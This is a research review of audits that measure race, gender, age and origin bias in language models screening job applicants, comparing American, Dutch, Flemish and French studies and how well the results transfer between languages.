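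In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base and finished versions of ten openly available models released in 2025 or later. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two profiles drawn from American labour-market data, and the model had to choose one candidate for an interview. The researchers varied the race, gender and age of one candidate and left the other unchanged. They covered 76 occupations and ran each pair of profiles ten times in each order, for a total of 121,600 prompts per model.

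Post-training moved the models towards Black and female applicants by between 1.1 and 1.5 points on average, but most of the racial shift came from two models. Gemma 3 chose Black applicants 7.1 points less often than White applicants before post-training and 0.2 points less often afterwards. Granite 4 went from choosing them 6.5 points less often to 1.0 point more often. Without these two models, the average racial shift was close to zero and not significant. The shift towards women was 1.1 points, and it fell to 0.5 points without one outlier but was still significant.

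The hypothesis may therefore explain some models but not models in general. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 behaved much as it predicts, except that they ended near equality instead of clearly favouring Black applicants. In the other eight, any racial gap in the finished model was, on average, already present in the base model. Bone and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the original training text affects a model's biases more than later training does. None of this work tested GPT-3.5-turbo. To explain the change between 2023 and 2024, researchers would need the base and finished versions of models from both years.

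The results for age were more consistent. After post-training, eight of the ten models became less likely to choose applicants over 45 rather than those under 35, and the average fall across all ten was 3.6 points. Granite 4 went from no age difference to a 10-point penalty for older applicants, while its penalty for Black applicants disappeared. A developer could therefore improve a model's result in a race audit while making its treatment of older applicants worse. The researchers could examine intermediate versions of one model family, Olmo 3, and traced the age penalty to the stage in which the model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's matching of candidates to jobs more than any other stage did.

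Similar models can also reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the finished ones excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, but the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Many firms using these models could turn away the same applicants, whereas a human recruiter's prejudice affects applicants to one firm.

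### Adding realistic details

Audit prompts are usually simpler than the ones employers use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of making them more realistic. They started with two existing tests in which models showed little bias once the prompt warned against discrimination. They kept the warnings but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page, such as Meta's. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

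With these details, models that had seemed fair showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several openly available ones. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Gao and colleagues found the same direction in most models from 2024 onwards, but the largest gap here is about four times their largest race gap. The size of the gaps varied unpredictably with the combination of details.

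An instruction to accept only the top 10% presumably also lowers the share of applicants a model accepts, so gaps measured with and without the instruction are not fully comparable. A lower acceptance rate would not explain gaps caused by the company description alone. An employer would not notice the problem by reading the model's explanations either, because when Karvonen and Marks asked for written reasoning, the models justified unequal decisions in neutral terms.

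They then tried to correct the bias inside the model. As a model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for two groups, for instance Black and White applicants, and found the direction in which they differed. At each layer of the model they applied a correction, which can be written as

New activation = old activation − (p − m) × u

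where u is that direction, scaled to length 1, p is how far the old activation extends along it, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. After the correction, both groups have the same value along that direction. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1.

They derived the directions from short invented scenarios and applied them to real CVs, so the correction carried over to a different kind of text. It's an open question whether it would carry over to another language. Making the correction requires access to the model's internal workings, which employers who use a model through a commercial service don't have.

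Other details push scores in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six openly available models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with differently worded job adverts. Adverts in "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at the exclusion of some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group, so these results may not apply to CVs in which only the name suggests the group.

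The finding still matters for translation, because a translator putting an American advert into French or Dutch has to choose words that may sound more or less assertive than the original. That difference alone could change a gender gap.

### Comparing candidates and estimating salaries

The same models can also pass or fail an audit depending on whether they score candidates or choose between them. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, so men's selection rate was 0.76 times women's, below the four-fifths threshold. When the models scored the same CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was negligible.

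Every CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name, so neither its quality nor its position explains the preference. The models had to pick one candidate, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. The paired test shows that gender affected the choice, while the scores suggest that the effect was too small to matter much when candidates differed clearly. The first result is more relevant to employers who use a model to break ties, and the second to those who invite everyone above a cutoff.

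The advantage for women seems to reverse in salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs for six ethnic groups and asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to estimate a salary. They prompted each model to answer both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The male version got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

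However, besides the different names and pronouns, men's CVs contained words such as "decisive" and women's contained words such as "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe men and women. Keita and colleagues tested these influences separately in a further experiment with 300 CVs and four of the models. Replacing the female-coded descriptions with male-coded ones raised the estimate in every case. With the descriptions held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three models, by $911 to $1,208. They significantly raised the senior expert's estimate only in Llama.

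The evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours women for callbacks but men for salaries is weak. It favoured women in Gao and colleagues' callback test and gave the male versions higher salaries in the main salary test. But when only the name, title and pronouns changed, its salary estimates did not differ significantly, and the small difference favoured women. DeepSeek is a better example of a reversal. DeepSeek-V3.1 called back women 2.12 percentage points more often than men, while the DeepSeek model in the salary test estimated salaries 1.47% higher for a man's name, title and pronouns when it played the ordinary recruiter. The two audits may have used different versions of DeepSeek, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

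Keita and colleagues also included Arab names, which most American audits leave out, although Arab applicants face discrimination in many European field tests. Differences between ethnic groups varied more from model to model than the gender gap did. When the models were given the role of an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. A European employer would need to know which model it would use before taking one of these results as the American audit's prediction for Arab applicants.

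### Newer models and the effect of the test itself

Audits of the most recent models have found smaller racial differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names on identical applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two openly available Chinese models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

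In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models accepted 56% of applicants, and the callback gap was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Black applicants' job ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction. These results are averages over five models, which can hide a gap in one of them. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If it had the same gap here and the other four models had none, the average gap would be about 0.2 points, so the two audits are compatible.

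A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities to some rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It reliably recovered large disparities but not the smallest ones. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could also rule out an average disadvantage of more than 0.052 places among four candidates. The hiring test used only 12 CVs, which limits how far this result applies to other jobs.

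Their results also show that an audit's design can affect its outcome. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any ethnic difference they measured. When four candidates' applications were identical or differed only in a hobby, the models always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates' qualifications varied.

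Side-by-side comparisons of identical CVs may show how a model behaves when a test is obvious, which could differ from how it treats real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether the models rated the candidates equally because they detected a test or because the applications were the same. They therefore based their ranking results on candidates with different qualifications and gave each group the same mix of strong and weak CVs.

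Comparisons between languages also need to account for the variation within English. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the race gaps of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B were 5.1 points apart, with the same names, vacancies and prompt. If one researcher tests GPT-3.5-turbo in English and another tests a later model in Dutch, a difference of that size could arise without any effect of language. Even to predict results in English, an employer would need to repeat the audit whenever the supplier updates the model or the firm starts using it to rank candidates instead of scoring them.

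## Audits of language models in Dutch, French and other European languages

When researchers repeat a US audit in Flanders, the language and the groups of applicants usually both change, so either could explain a different result. Lippens's audit of GPT-3.5, run in June 2023, partly separates the two effects because he used both American and local names on Dutch CVs.

### GPT-3.5 and Flemish vacancies

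GPT-3.5 rated each of the 34,560 combinations of vacancy and CV from 1 to 100. The instructions, vacancies and CVs were all in Dutch. The jobs covered 23 occupations, from administrative assistant to truck driver, and every applicant had a suitable degree and enough experience. Most of the American names came from the survey by Crabtree and colleagues, and the Turkish, Central African and Eastern European ones from the Flemish survey by Martiniello and Verhaeghe.

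Applicants with Dutch names averaged 67.62 points and all the others 65.92. The table shows how far each group scored below applicants with Dutch names, its discrimination ratio at a cutoff of 75, and the ratios that Lippens gives for human recruiters. The field tests have a single category for Black applicants, so the figures for that category appear twice.

| Group | Points below Dutch names | GPT-3.5 ratio | Recruiters in Belgium | Recruiters worldwide |
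|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European | 2.42 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 0.81 | – | 0.67 |
| Black American | 1.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Turkish | 1.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hispanic | 1.63 | 0.83 | – | 0.92 |
| Central African | 1.55 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Arab | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| White American | 0.96 | 0.93 | – | – |

All eight penalties are statistically significant but small compared with the other differences between scores. The applicant's group and a technical setting of the model together explain 0.5% of the variation in scores. Adding gender and the characteristics of the job raises the share to 17%.

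The White American penalty is the most useful result for judging transfer. White Americans are the majority in their own country, as people with Dutch names are in Flanders, yet candidates with White American names lost 0.96 points. Lippens attributes this at least partly to the prompt language, since a Dutch name fits a Dutch text better than an American one does. Black and White American names fit a Dutch text equally poorly, so the language should affect both alike. He therefore attributes the 0.88-point gap between them mainly to ethnicity. On this reading, about half of the penalty for Black American names comes from language and half from ethnicity.

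But GPT-3.5 may have preferred local applicants for Flemish jobs, whatever the language of the application. Every CV stated Belgian nationality, though an American name could still suggest someone who had moved to Belgium. The audit didn't test the same applications in English, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. In English, Dutch names should lose their advantage if the match between name and language matters, but keep it if the model favours locals.

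### The order of groups and the effect of the cutoff

A cutoff of 75 is reasonable for comparing GPT-3.5 with employers, because the model then invites about the same share of applicants as employers do in field experiments.

GPT-3.5's ranking of applicant groups looks more like the Belgian order than the worldwide one. Worldwide, Arab applicants do worst and Hispanic applicants best. In Belgium, Eastern Europeans do worst, followed by Arab, Turkish and Black applicants. The model's ratios follow the Belgian sequence, with Turkish and Central African names tied. This agreement is fragile, because the four ratios lie between 0.83 and 0.86, and by average score Arab applicants did better than Turkish and Central African ones.

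Belgian recruiters and GPT-3.5 differ far more clearly in how much their treatment varies between groups. The recruiters' ratios run from 0.73 to 1.00, so they treat some minorities much worse than others, while GPT-3.5 penalised nearly all foreign names to a similar degree. GPT-3.5 would pass the four-fifths rule for every group at this cutoff, but Belgian recruiters would fail it for Eastern European and Arab applicants.

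Lippens concludes that the model discriminated less against most groups than the average recruiter does, though he warns that the name lists and comparison groups differ. A less biased model could still make the whole process more biased if recruiters then choose among the applicants it selects. If the model's ratio for Arab applicants is 0.85 and recruiters then treat those it selects at the Belgian employers' ratio of 0.79, the combined ratio is 0.67.

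Applicants with Dutch names had the advantage at every cutoff from 50 to 79, though its size varied with the cutoff. Almost everyone passes when the cutoff is below 50, and almost nobody does when it is 80 or higher. An auditor who compares Dutch scores with English ones should therefore choose cutoffs that invite the same share of applicants in both languages, even if the cutoffs differ.

### Differences between names, jobs and genders

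Among the Central African men's names, Gaetan Bihsinga averaged 62.64 and Tanguy Mangala 69.69, a difference of 7 points. Among the Turkish women's names, Esma Aydin averaged 63.65 and Meryem Yüksel 68.78. Lippens takes such differences as a sign that the model's bias varies from name to name, although he also warns about rare names.

That warning deserves more weight than the examples. The audit used 812 combinations of first name and surname, and each received about 43 ratings on average, each for a different vacancy. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 13 points, so the average for a typical name would be off by about 2 points through chance alone. There were about 45 names for each gender within each group. Even if names made no difference, the highest and lowest of 45 such averages would usually differ by 8 or 9 points.

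A 7-point difference between two names picked from the extremes is therefore weak evidence. A researcher would have to test both names on the same large set of vacancies to find out whether GPT-3.5 really preferred Tanguy Mangala. The group averages don't have this problem, because each is based on 3,840 ratings.

Women and men scored almost the same overall, 0.07 points apart. The Turkish group was the only exception that survived correction for multiple tests. Based on Lippens's coefficients, Turkish women scored about 1.2 points below Turkish men, whereas women with Dutch names scored 0.6 points above men with Dutch names. Martiniello and Verhaeghe found that Flemish people often misjudge the gender of Turkish names, so local employers might not show the same pattern even if they shared the bias.

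The near-zero average for gender also combines opposite results in different occupations. Women scored 2.2 points lower than men as site managers but 2.5 points higher as sellers of clothing accessories. An English audit of teachers and a Dutch audit of site managers could therefore produce different results for gender simply because they cover different occupations.

The ethnic gap was somewhat larger in jobs that demanded better language skills. Minority applicants scored 1.3 points below Dutch-named ones when the vacancy asked for good Dutch, and 1.9 points below when it asked for very good Dutch. For English, the gaps were 1.2 and 2.0 points. All the CVs for a vacancy listed the same language skills, so the model may have inferred fluency from the name, as some French employers seem to. Lippens calls this statistical discrimination. The margins of error are wide enough that the increase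 may not be real.

He also reports more bias in full-time jobs and daytime work, and interprets this as a penalty in better jobs. But only 60 of the 1,920 vacancies were part-time, too few to show that the model treated applicants for part-time jobs more equally.

Lippens also tested the effect of changing the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. The ethnic bias didn't change, and Lippens suggests that it therefore comes from the original training text. The test can't show this, because temperature only affects how the finished model picks its words, and bias from post-training would also persist.

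### A Dutch benchmark with one-sentence applicants

*A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark for hiring decisions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone can put to a new model, so it is easier to repeat than an audit like Lippens's. This one is part of the AI Validation Team's *LLM Benchmarks*, a Dutch government project meant to inform public bodies, companies and citizens about the models they might use.

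A typical question describes a person with extensive experience who is being interviewed for a job as a data scientist in an innovation department, and the model decides whether to hire them. None of the questions contains a CV. The explicit version gives the applicant's nationality, such as Surinamese, Moroccan or Dutch, or their gender. The implicit version gives only a first name, such as Avinash, Yassine or Daan.

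Burema and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Dutch model GEITje-7B-Ultra and the European model EuroLLM-9B-Instruct. All four showed some bias by gender or country of origin and were sensitive to how the prompt was written. An earlier master's thesis, *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Burema, 2025), reached the same two conclusions about the same models using handwritten Dutch prompts.

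Sensitivity to wording makes languages very hard to compare. Any translation changes the wording, so a researcher who translates one Dutch question into English and gets a different gap doesn't know whether the language or the phrasing caused it. To show that language caused it, they would need to test several phrasings in each language and find a larger difference between the languages than between phrasings within each one.

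Short questions take little computation to run, and these use groups that matter in the Netherlands. But when a question describes someone only as experienced and Moroccan, nationality is much of the information available to the model. A full CV and vacancy give it much more to base a decision on. A gap on the benchmark could therefore shrink in real screening, though it could also grow, because a long CV contains more facts that the model could weigh differently for different people.

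### Amsterdam's public comparison of models

The city of Amsterdam used the benchmark to compare models for its own civil servants. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, report results for 31 models, and the public can look them up in the City of Amsterdam's *Dutch LLM Overview*, an online dashboard. The score for origin is

Origin score = (largest gap in the explicit version + largest gap in the implicit version) ÷ 2

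where the largest gap is the hiring rate of the most favoured group minus that of the least favoured. The score for gender works in the same way.

This score doesn't show which group a model favours. A model that favours Moroccan over Dutch applicants by 10 points gets the same score as one that does the reverse, so the dashboard can't show whether the direction of a gap transfers from English. Erratic answers also raise the score, because random errors push some group to the top and another to the bottom, which is more likely when there are more groups.

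The dashboard gives Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an origin gap of 10% and labels this high. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 0%. Samson and colleagues publish the two versions separately as "gender prompts" and "name prompts", which appear to correspond to the explicit and implicit cues. The table shows a selection in percentage points.

| Model | Origin, explicit | Origin, name only | Gender, explicit | Gender, name only |
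|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 22 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 12 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 70B | 9 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
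| Llama-3.3-70B, compressed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most models treated applicants more unequally when the question stated their origin or gender than when only their names indicated it. Across all 31 models, the origin gap averaged 5.8 points when the question stated origin and 2.7 points with names alone. The gender gap averaged 5.1 points when the question stated gender and 1.2 points with names alone.

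Part of this difference may arise because the explicit questions and the first names describe different groups. A "Moroccan person" may hold only Moroccan citizenship and need a work permit, whereas an applicant named Yassine may well be Dutch. The explicit gender questions also include non-binary applicants, whom first names don't identify, so Gemma 3's 23-point gap could be between non-binary applicants and everyone else, with women and men treated alike.

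Averaging the two versions hides a difference that matters to employers. Gemma 3 27B gets an origin score of 7, the average of 14 when nationality is stated and 0 when only a name is given. The 0 is most relevant to a firm whose applicants give their name but not their nationality, and the 14 to a firm that asks for nationality, as the Flemish CV template does. Amsterdam had a reason to simplify, because even technical people among the 18 of its staff who were interviewed struggled to make sense of raw benchmark scores.

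The dashboard labels Qwen3-8B's gender gap of 7% as low, but that figure is the average of a 13-point gap in the explicit version and a 1-point gap with names. A 13-point gap would break the four-fifths rule whenever the model hired fewer than 65% of the most favoured group. The dashboard's scores for age and disability come from a different test, which asks questions such as whether a grandmother or a daughter is more forgetful, so they are weak evidence about bias in hiring.

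### What the Dutch scores can and cannot distinguish

Compressing a model changed its results on the same questions. Developers compress models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, so that they run on cheaper hardware. After compression, Qwen3-32B's explicit gender gap fell from 12 points to 5, while its explicit origin gap rose from 5 to 8. An employer who runs a compressed copy can't assume that an audit of the full model applies, even in the same language.

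Further training may have had a larger effect, but the evidence is ambiguous. DeepSeek made R1 Llama 70B by training Llama-3.3-70B on the output of its own reasoning model. With names alone, the original had gaps of 2 points for origin and 1 for gender, and DeepSeek's version had 10 and 12. The larger gaps could come from bias added after the original training or from erratic answers. DeepSeek's version had the lowest factuality score of all 31 models, only a little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Samson and colleagues turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which may have impaired a model built to reason.

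A gap of zero is just as hard to interpret. Several weak models scored 0 or close to it on everything, among them the Dutch models GEITje and Fietje 2 and the small SmolLM3. A model that gives everyone the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", has no gap and a ratio of 1, whatever associations it has with each group. The question describes the applicant as very experienced and gives no reason to refuse, so a uniform "yes" is quite plausible.

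The same penalty can disappear from the score even if the model rejects a few applicants. Suppose a model's odds of hiring minority applicants are 0.7 times its odds of hiring majority applicants. If it hires 50% of the majority, it hires 41% of the minority, a gap of about 9 points. If it hires 99% of the majority, it hires 98.6% of the minority, and the gap rounds to zero. Samson and colleagues do not publish hiring rates, so readers can't tell which zeros reflect equal treatment and which occur because the model hires almost everyone.

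Burema and colleagues found some bias in GEITje, while Amsterdam recorded gaps of 0 for gender and origin in both versions. The two teams may have used different settings or summarised the answers differently. Neither result shows how GEITje would treat applicants for a job about which it often refuses to answer.

The results offer no simple rule for choosing a less biased model. Samson and colleagues found no clear relationship between bias and price, and only a weak tendency for more capable models to show more bias. Choosing a European developer does not guarantee low bias either. The Swiss Apertus models and the EuroLLM models had average origin scores of 2 points or less, but the French company Mistral's 7B model had the largest gap of all when only the name varied. The City of Amsterdam advises users to investigate bias in the specific application.

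### Models that appear in American and Dutch audits

Amsterdam's audit included three models from Gao and colleagues' American audit, one in compressed form. The table compares the sizes of their gaps in percentage points, using only the Dutch questions that varied the name. All the American gaps favoured Black applicants or women, although the race gap for Llama-3.3-70B was not significant.

| Model | Race gap, American | Origin gap, Dutch | Gender gap, American | Gender gap, Dutch |
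|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap of all 14 models in the American audit but none in the Dutch one. Llama-3.3-70B had almost no race gap in the American audit but the largest Dutch origin gap of these three. An employer who used the American results to choose the least biased of the three would have chosen the one with the largest gaps on the Dutch name questions.

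This is still not a clean test of transfer, because the American audit compared Black with White Americans, while the Dutch one compared people of Surinamese, Moroccan, Dutch and other origins. A model could favour Black Americans and show no bias for or against the minorities in the Dutch audit, whatever the language. The tasks also differed, since the American audit described each applicant in a profile and the Dutch one used only a sentence.

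The base rates probably differed too. Llama-3.1-8B called back 42% of applicants in the American audit, which left room for a large gap between groups. If it hired nearly everyone in the Dutch test, the same bias could have been there without showing up in the results. With three models and this many differences between the audits, the reversed order is only a reason not to assume that audit results transfer.

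The GPT-3.5 results can be compared more closely between English and Dutch, because Lippens's Dutch CVs included Black and White American names, the same groups that An and colleagues tested in English. In English, An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.30 points below White men and Black women 0.16 points above White women, on a scale of 0 to 100. Lippens's coefficients imply that in Dutch, Black American men scored 0.23 points below White American men, and Black American women 1.54 points below White American women.

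The result for men is nearly the same in both languages, while the result for women changes direction. The Dutch prompt may not be the cause, because Lippens did not test this particular contrast, and the two audits also used different jobs, CVs and name lists, and perhaps different versions of the model. Even the English audits of GPT-3.5 disagree about which group it favours.

### A French freelance marketplace

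The French evidence comes from a test with much richer applications. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) audited Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025. They work for Malt, a European marketplace that matches freelancers with clients, and chose this model partly because the platform they studied uses it.

The researchers built 10,800 profiles of software developers in France and 16 project descriptions from realistic characteristics, such as skills, experience, daily rate and ratings from earlier clients. Each characteristic varied independently of the others, so no group had better qualifications. The first names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The model read every profile with every project, in French, and gave a probability of hiring on a ten-point scale, where 2.5 meant 25%. The researchers averaged three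 ratings for each of the 172,800 pairs. The scores averaged 6.5 and ranged from 3 to 9.

Qualifications affected the scores far more than names did. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform by 1.2, and unsuitable skills by 0.7. A woman's name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001, but neither effect was statistically significant.

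Relative to the spread of scores, this effect is much smaller than the one Lippens found. GPT-3.5's penalty for Arab names was about 0.11 standard deviations, while Gemini's average difference was under 0.001. The models were released well over a year apart, and the jobs and types of application differed, so the gap between the results may not be due to French at all. French employers in the Dares test, which included software developers, did penalise North African names.

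Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the model weighted characteristics differently for different groups, even though the groups' average scores were equal. When a profile matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arab men, which put them 0.045 points ahead in that situation. Their penalty for having no record on the platform was 0.068 points larger, which left them 0.094 points behind.

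These effects cancel out on average only because the researchers gave every combination of characteristics equal weight, and real applicants don't come in equal proportions. Freelancers with Arabic names would lose points on average if many of them were new to the platform, even with the same model. The loss would be small, since 0.094 points is less than one percentage point of hiring probability, but a firm that invites only its top few candidates might still pass over someone because of it.

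The model also penalised women more than men for charging less than the client offered and for lacking experience in the client's industry, but less for charging more or having too little experience overall. Both women and Arab men scored slightly lower when the project was remote. The researchers left out Arab women because so few work as developers on the platform, so the audit could not detect a combined penalty like the one GPT-3.5 gave Turkish women.

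The near-zero averages may also depend on the task and the occupation. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank profiles side by side, applicants' social and demographic characteristics mattered more. They also found a slight average gender difference for web content writing, an occupation where most of the platform's freelancers are women.

French marks gender in many job titles and adjectives, a difficulty that English audits mostly avoid. A man may describe himself as a *développeur* and a woman as a *développeuse*, so an auditor who translates a CV into French and swaps only the first name may end up with a woman described in masculine forms. Correcting the grammar makes the CV natural, but it also repeats the applicant's gender throughout the text, which gives the model a stronger cue than the English version did. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest testing languages that mark gender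 less explicitly, because this could affect how a model interprets an applicant.

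## Experiments that change only the language

Few researchers have shown one model the same applicants in two languages while keeping everything else fixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) comes closest for a European language, with matched prompts in English and Dutch, but only two of its 70 decisions are job offers. Other researchers have either changed the language of a prompt that contains little more than a name, or repeated a hiring audit in one new language and compared the results with older English ones.

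### The same 70 decisions in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They took 70 short texts from an earlier American audit. Each text describes a person's request, gives arguments for and against it, and asks whether to approve it. The requests include mortgages, visas, parole and organ transplants. Huijzer and Chen replaced American details with neutral ones, changing "State Department" to "Ministry of Foreign Affairs", for example. They then used the model Claude 3 to translate the texts into Dutch, and a reviewer checked the translations.

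The researchers repeated every request for men and women aged 25, 45 and 65 from six backgrounds: Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American and Mexican. The explicit version stated the person's gender and background, while the other version suggested them with one of four names. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both since replaced, had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes". This measure picks up preferences too small to change the answer.

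A regression then estimated a coefficient in log odds for each background, relative to European-Americans. A coefficient of 0.1 means the odds of a "yes" are about 10% higher.

Some preferences carried over from English to Dutch. Women had a positive coefficient relative to men in both languages, for both models and with both kinds of cue, although the effect of names alone was significant only for GPT-3.5 in Dutch. African-Americans always had a positive coefficient relative to European-Americans, and 25-year-olds had one relative to 65-year-olds. Huijzer and Chen conclude that the patterns were broadly similar in the two languages, with notable differences for some groups.

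That conclusion fits the American groups better than the Dutch ones. When GPT-4o saw only names, Dutch names raised the odds of a "yes" by 14% in English (coefficient +0.134) and lowered them by 11% in Dutch (−0.118), compared with European-American names. An employer in Utrecht who relied on the English result would get the direction of the bias wrong for the local majority.

The same problem affects the comparison that matters most to a Dutch employer, between local minorities and the local majority. With names only, GPT-4o's coefficient for Turkish applicants was 0.065 lower than for Dutch applicants in English and 0.091 higher in Dutch. The direction changed with the language in five of the eight such comparisons, which cover Turkish and Moroccan applicants, two models and two kinds of cue. That is about as often as chance would predict, so the English results were of little use for predicting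 which group would do better in Dutch. Most of the differences are small, and Huijzer and Chen did not test them for significance, so the changes may be noise.

### How well the ranking of groups carried over

A rank correlation summarises how far two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

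where n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's two ranks. The table applies it to GPT-4o's coefficients when the prompt contained only names.

| Background | English coefficient | Rank | Dutch coefficient | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | +0.206 | 1 | +0.043 | 3 | 4 |
| African-American | +0.157 | 2 | +0.051 | 2 | 0 |
| Dutch | +0.134 | 3 | −0.118 | 6 | 9 |
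| Mexican | +0.120 | 4 | +0.061 | 1 | 9 |
| Turkish | +0.069 | 5 | −0.027 | 5 | 0 |
| European-American | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156 ÷ 210, or 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.49 for GPT-4o when the text states the background. For GPT-3.5 the correlations are higher, at 0.71 with stated backgrounds and 0.83 with names.

Six groups are too few for firm conclusions. Even a correlation of 0.83 between two orderings of six groups narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The numbers are still informative when compared with the effect of changing something other than the language.

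| What changes | Rank correlations |
|---|---|
| English to Dutch, GPT-3.5 | 0.71 (stated), 0.83 (names) |
| English to Dutch, GPT-4o | 0.49 (stated), 0.26 (names) |
| Stated background to names, GPT-3.5 | 0.54 (English), 0.66 (Dutch) |
| Stated background to names, GPT-4o | 0.60 (English), 0.66 (Dutch) |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, English | 0.60 (stated), −0.37 (names) |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Dutch | 0.60 (stated), 0.49 (names) |

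Translating the prompt changed GPT-3.5's ranking of the groups less than replacing a stated background with a name did, but it changed GPT-4o's ranking more. The lowest correlation was between the two models' rankings when both received English prompts with names. An auditor who tested GPT-3.5 in English could therefore have predicted its ranking in Dutch better than GPT-4o's ranking in English.

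### Whether the gaps were larger in Dutch

Huijzer and Chen also report that, in an analysis by subject, such as finance or education, differences between groups were 46% larger in Dutch than in English. Across all 70 requests, the gap between the most and least favoured backgrounds averaged 2.6 percentage points in English and 3.5 in Dutch, about 35% more.

This increase is hard to interpret partly because the base rate also changed. When the text stated the background, GPT-3.5's average probability of "yes" was 52.8% in English and 79.2% in Dutch, although the requests and arguments were the same. With names, it was 50.2% in English and 78.8% in Dutch. GPT-4o's average fell from about 83% in English to 81% in Dutch. A firm that used GPT-3.5 with the same cutoff in both languages would have approved many more people in Dutch.

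Whether GPT-3.5 was more biased in Dutch than in English depends on the measure. When the text stated applicants' backgrounds, the model favoured African-American applicants most and Turkish applicants least. The gap between the two groups' rates grew from 4.4 points in English to 5.6 in Dutch, and the difference between their regression coefficients nearly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.57. But the ratio of the Turkish to the African-American rate was about the same, moving slightly closer to equality, from 0.92 to 0.93.

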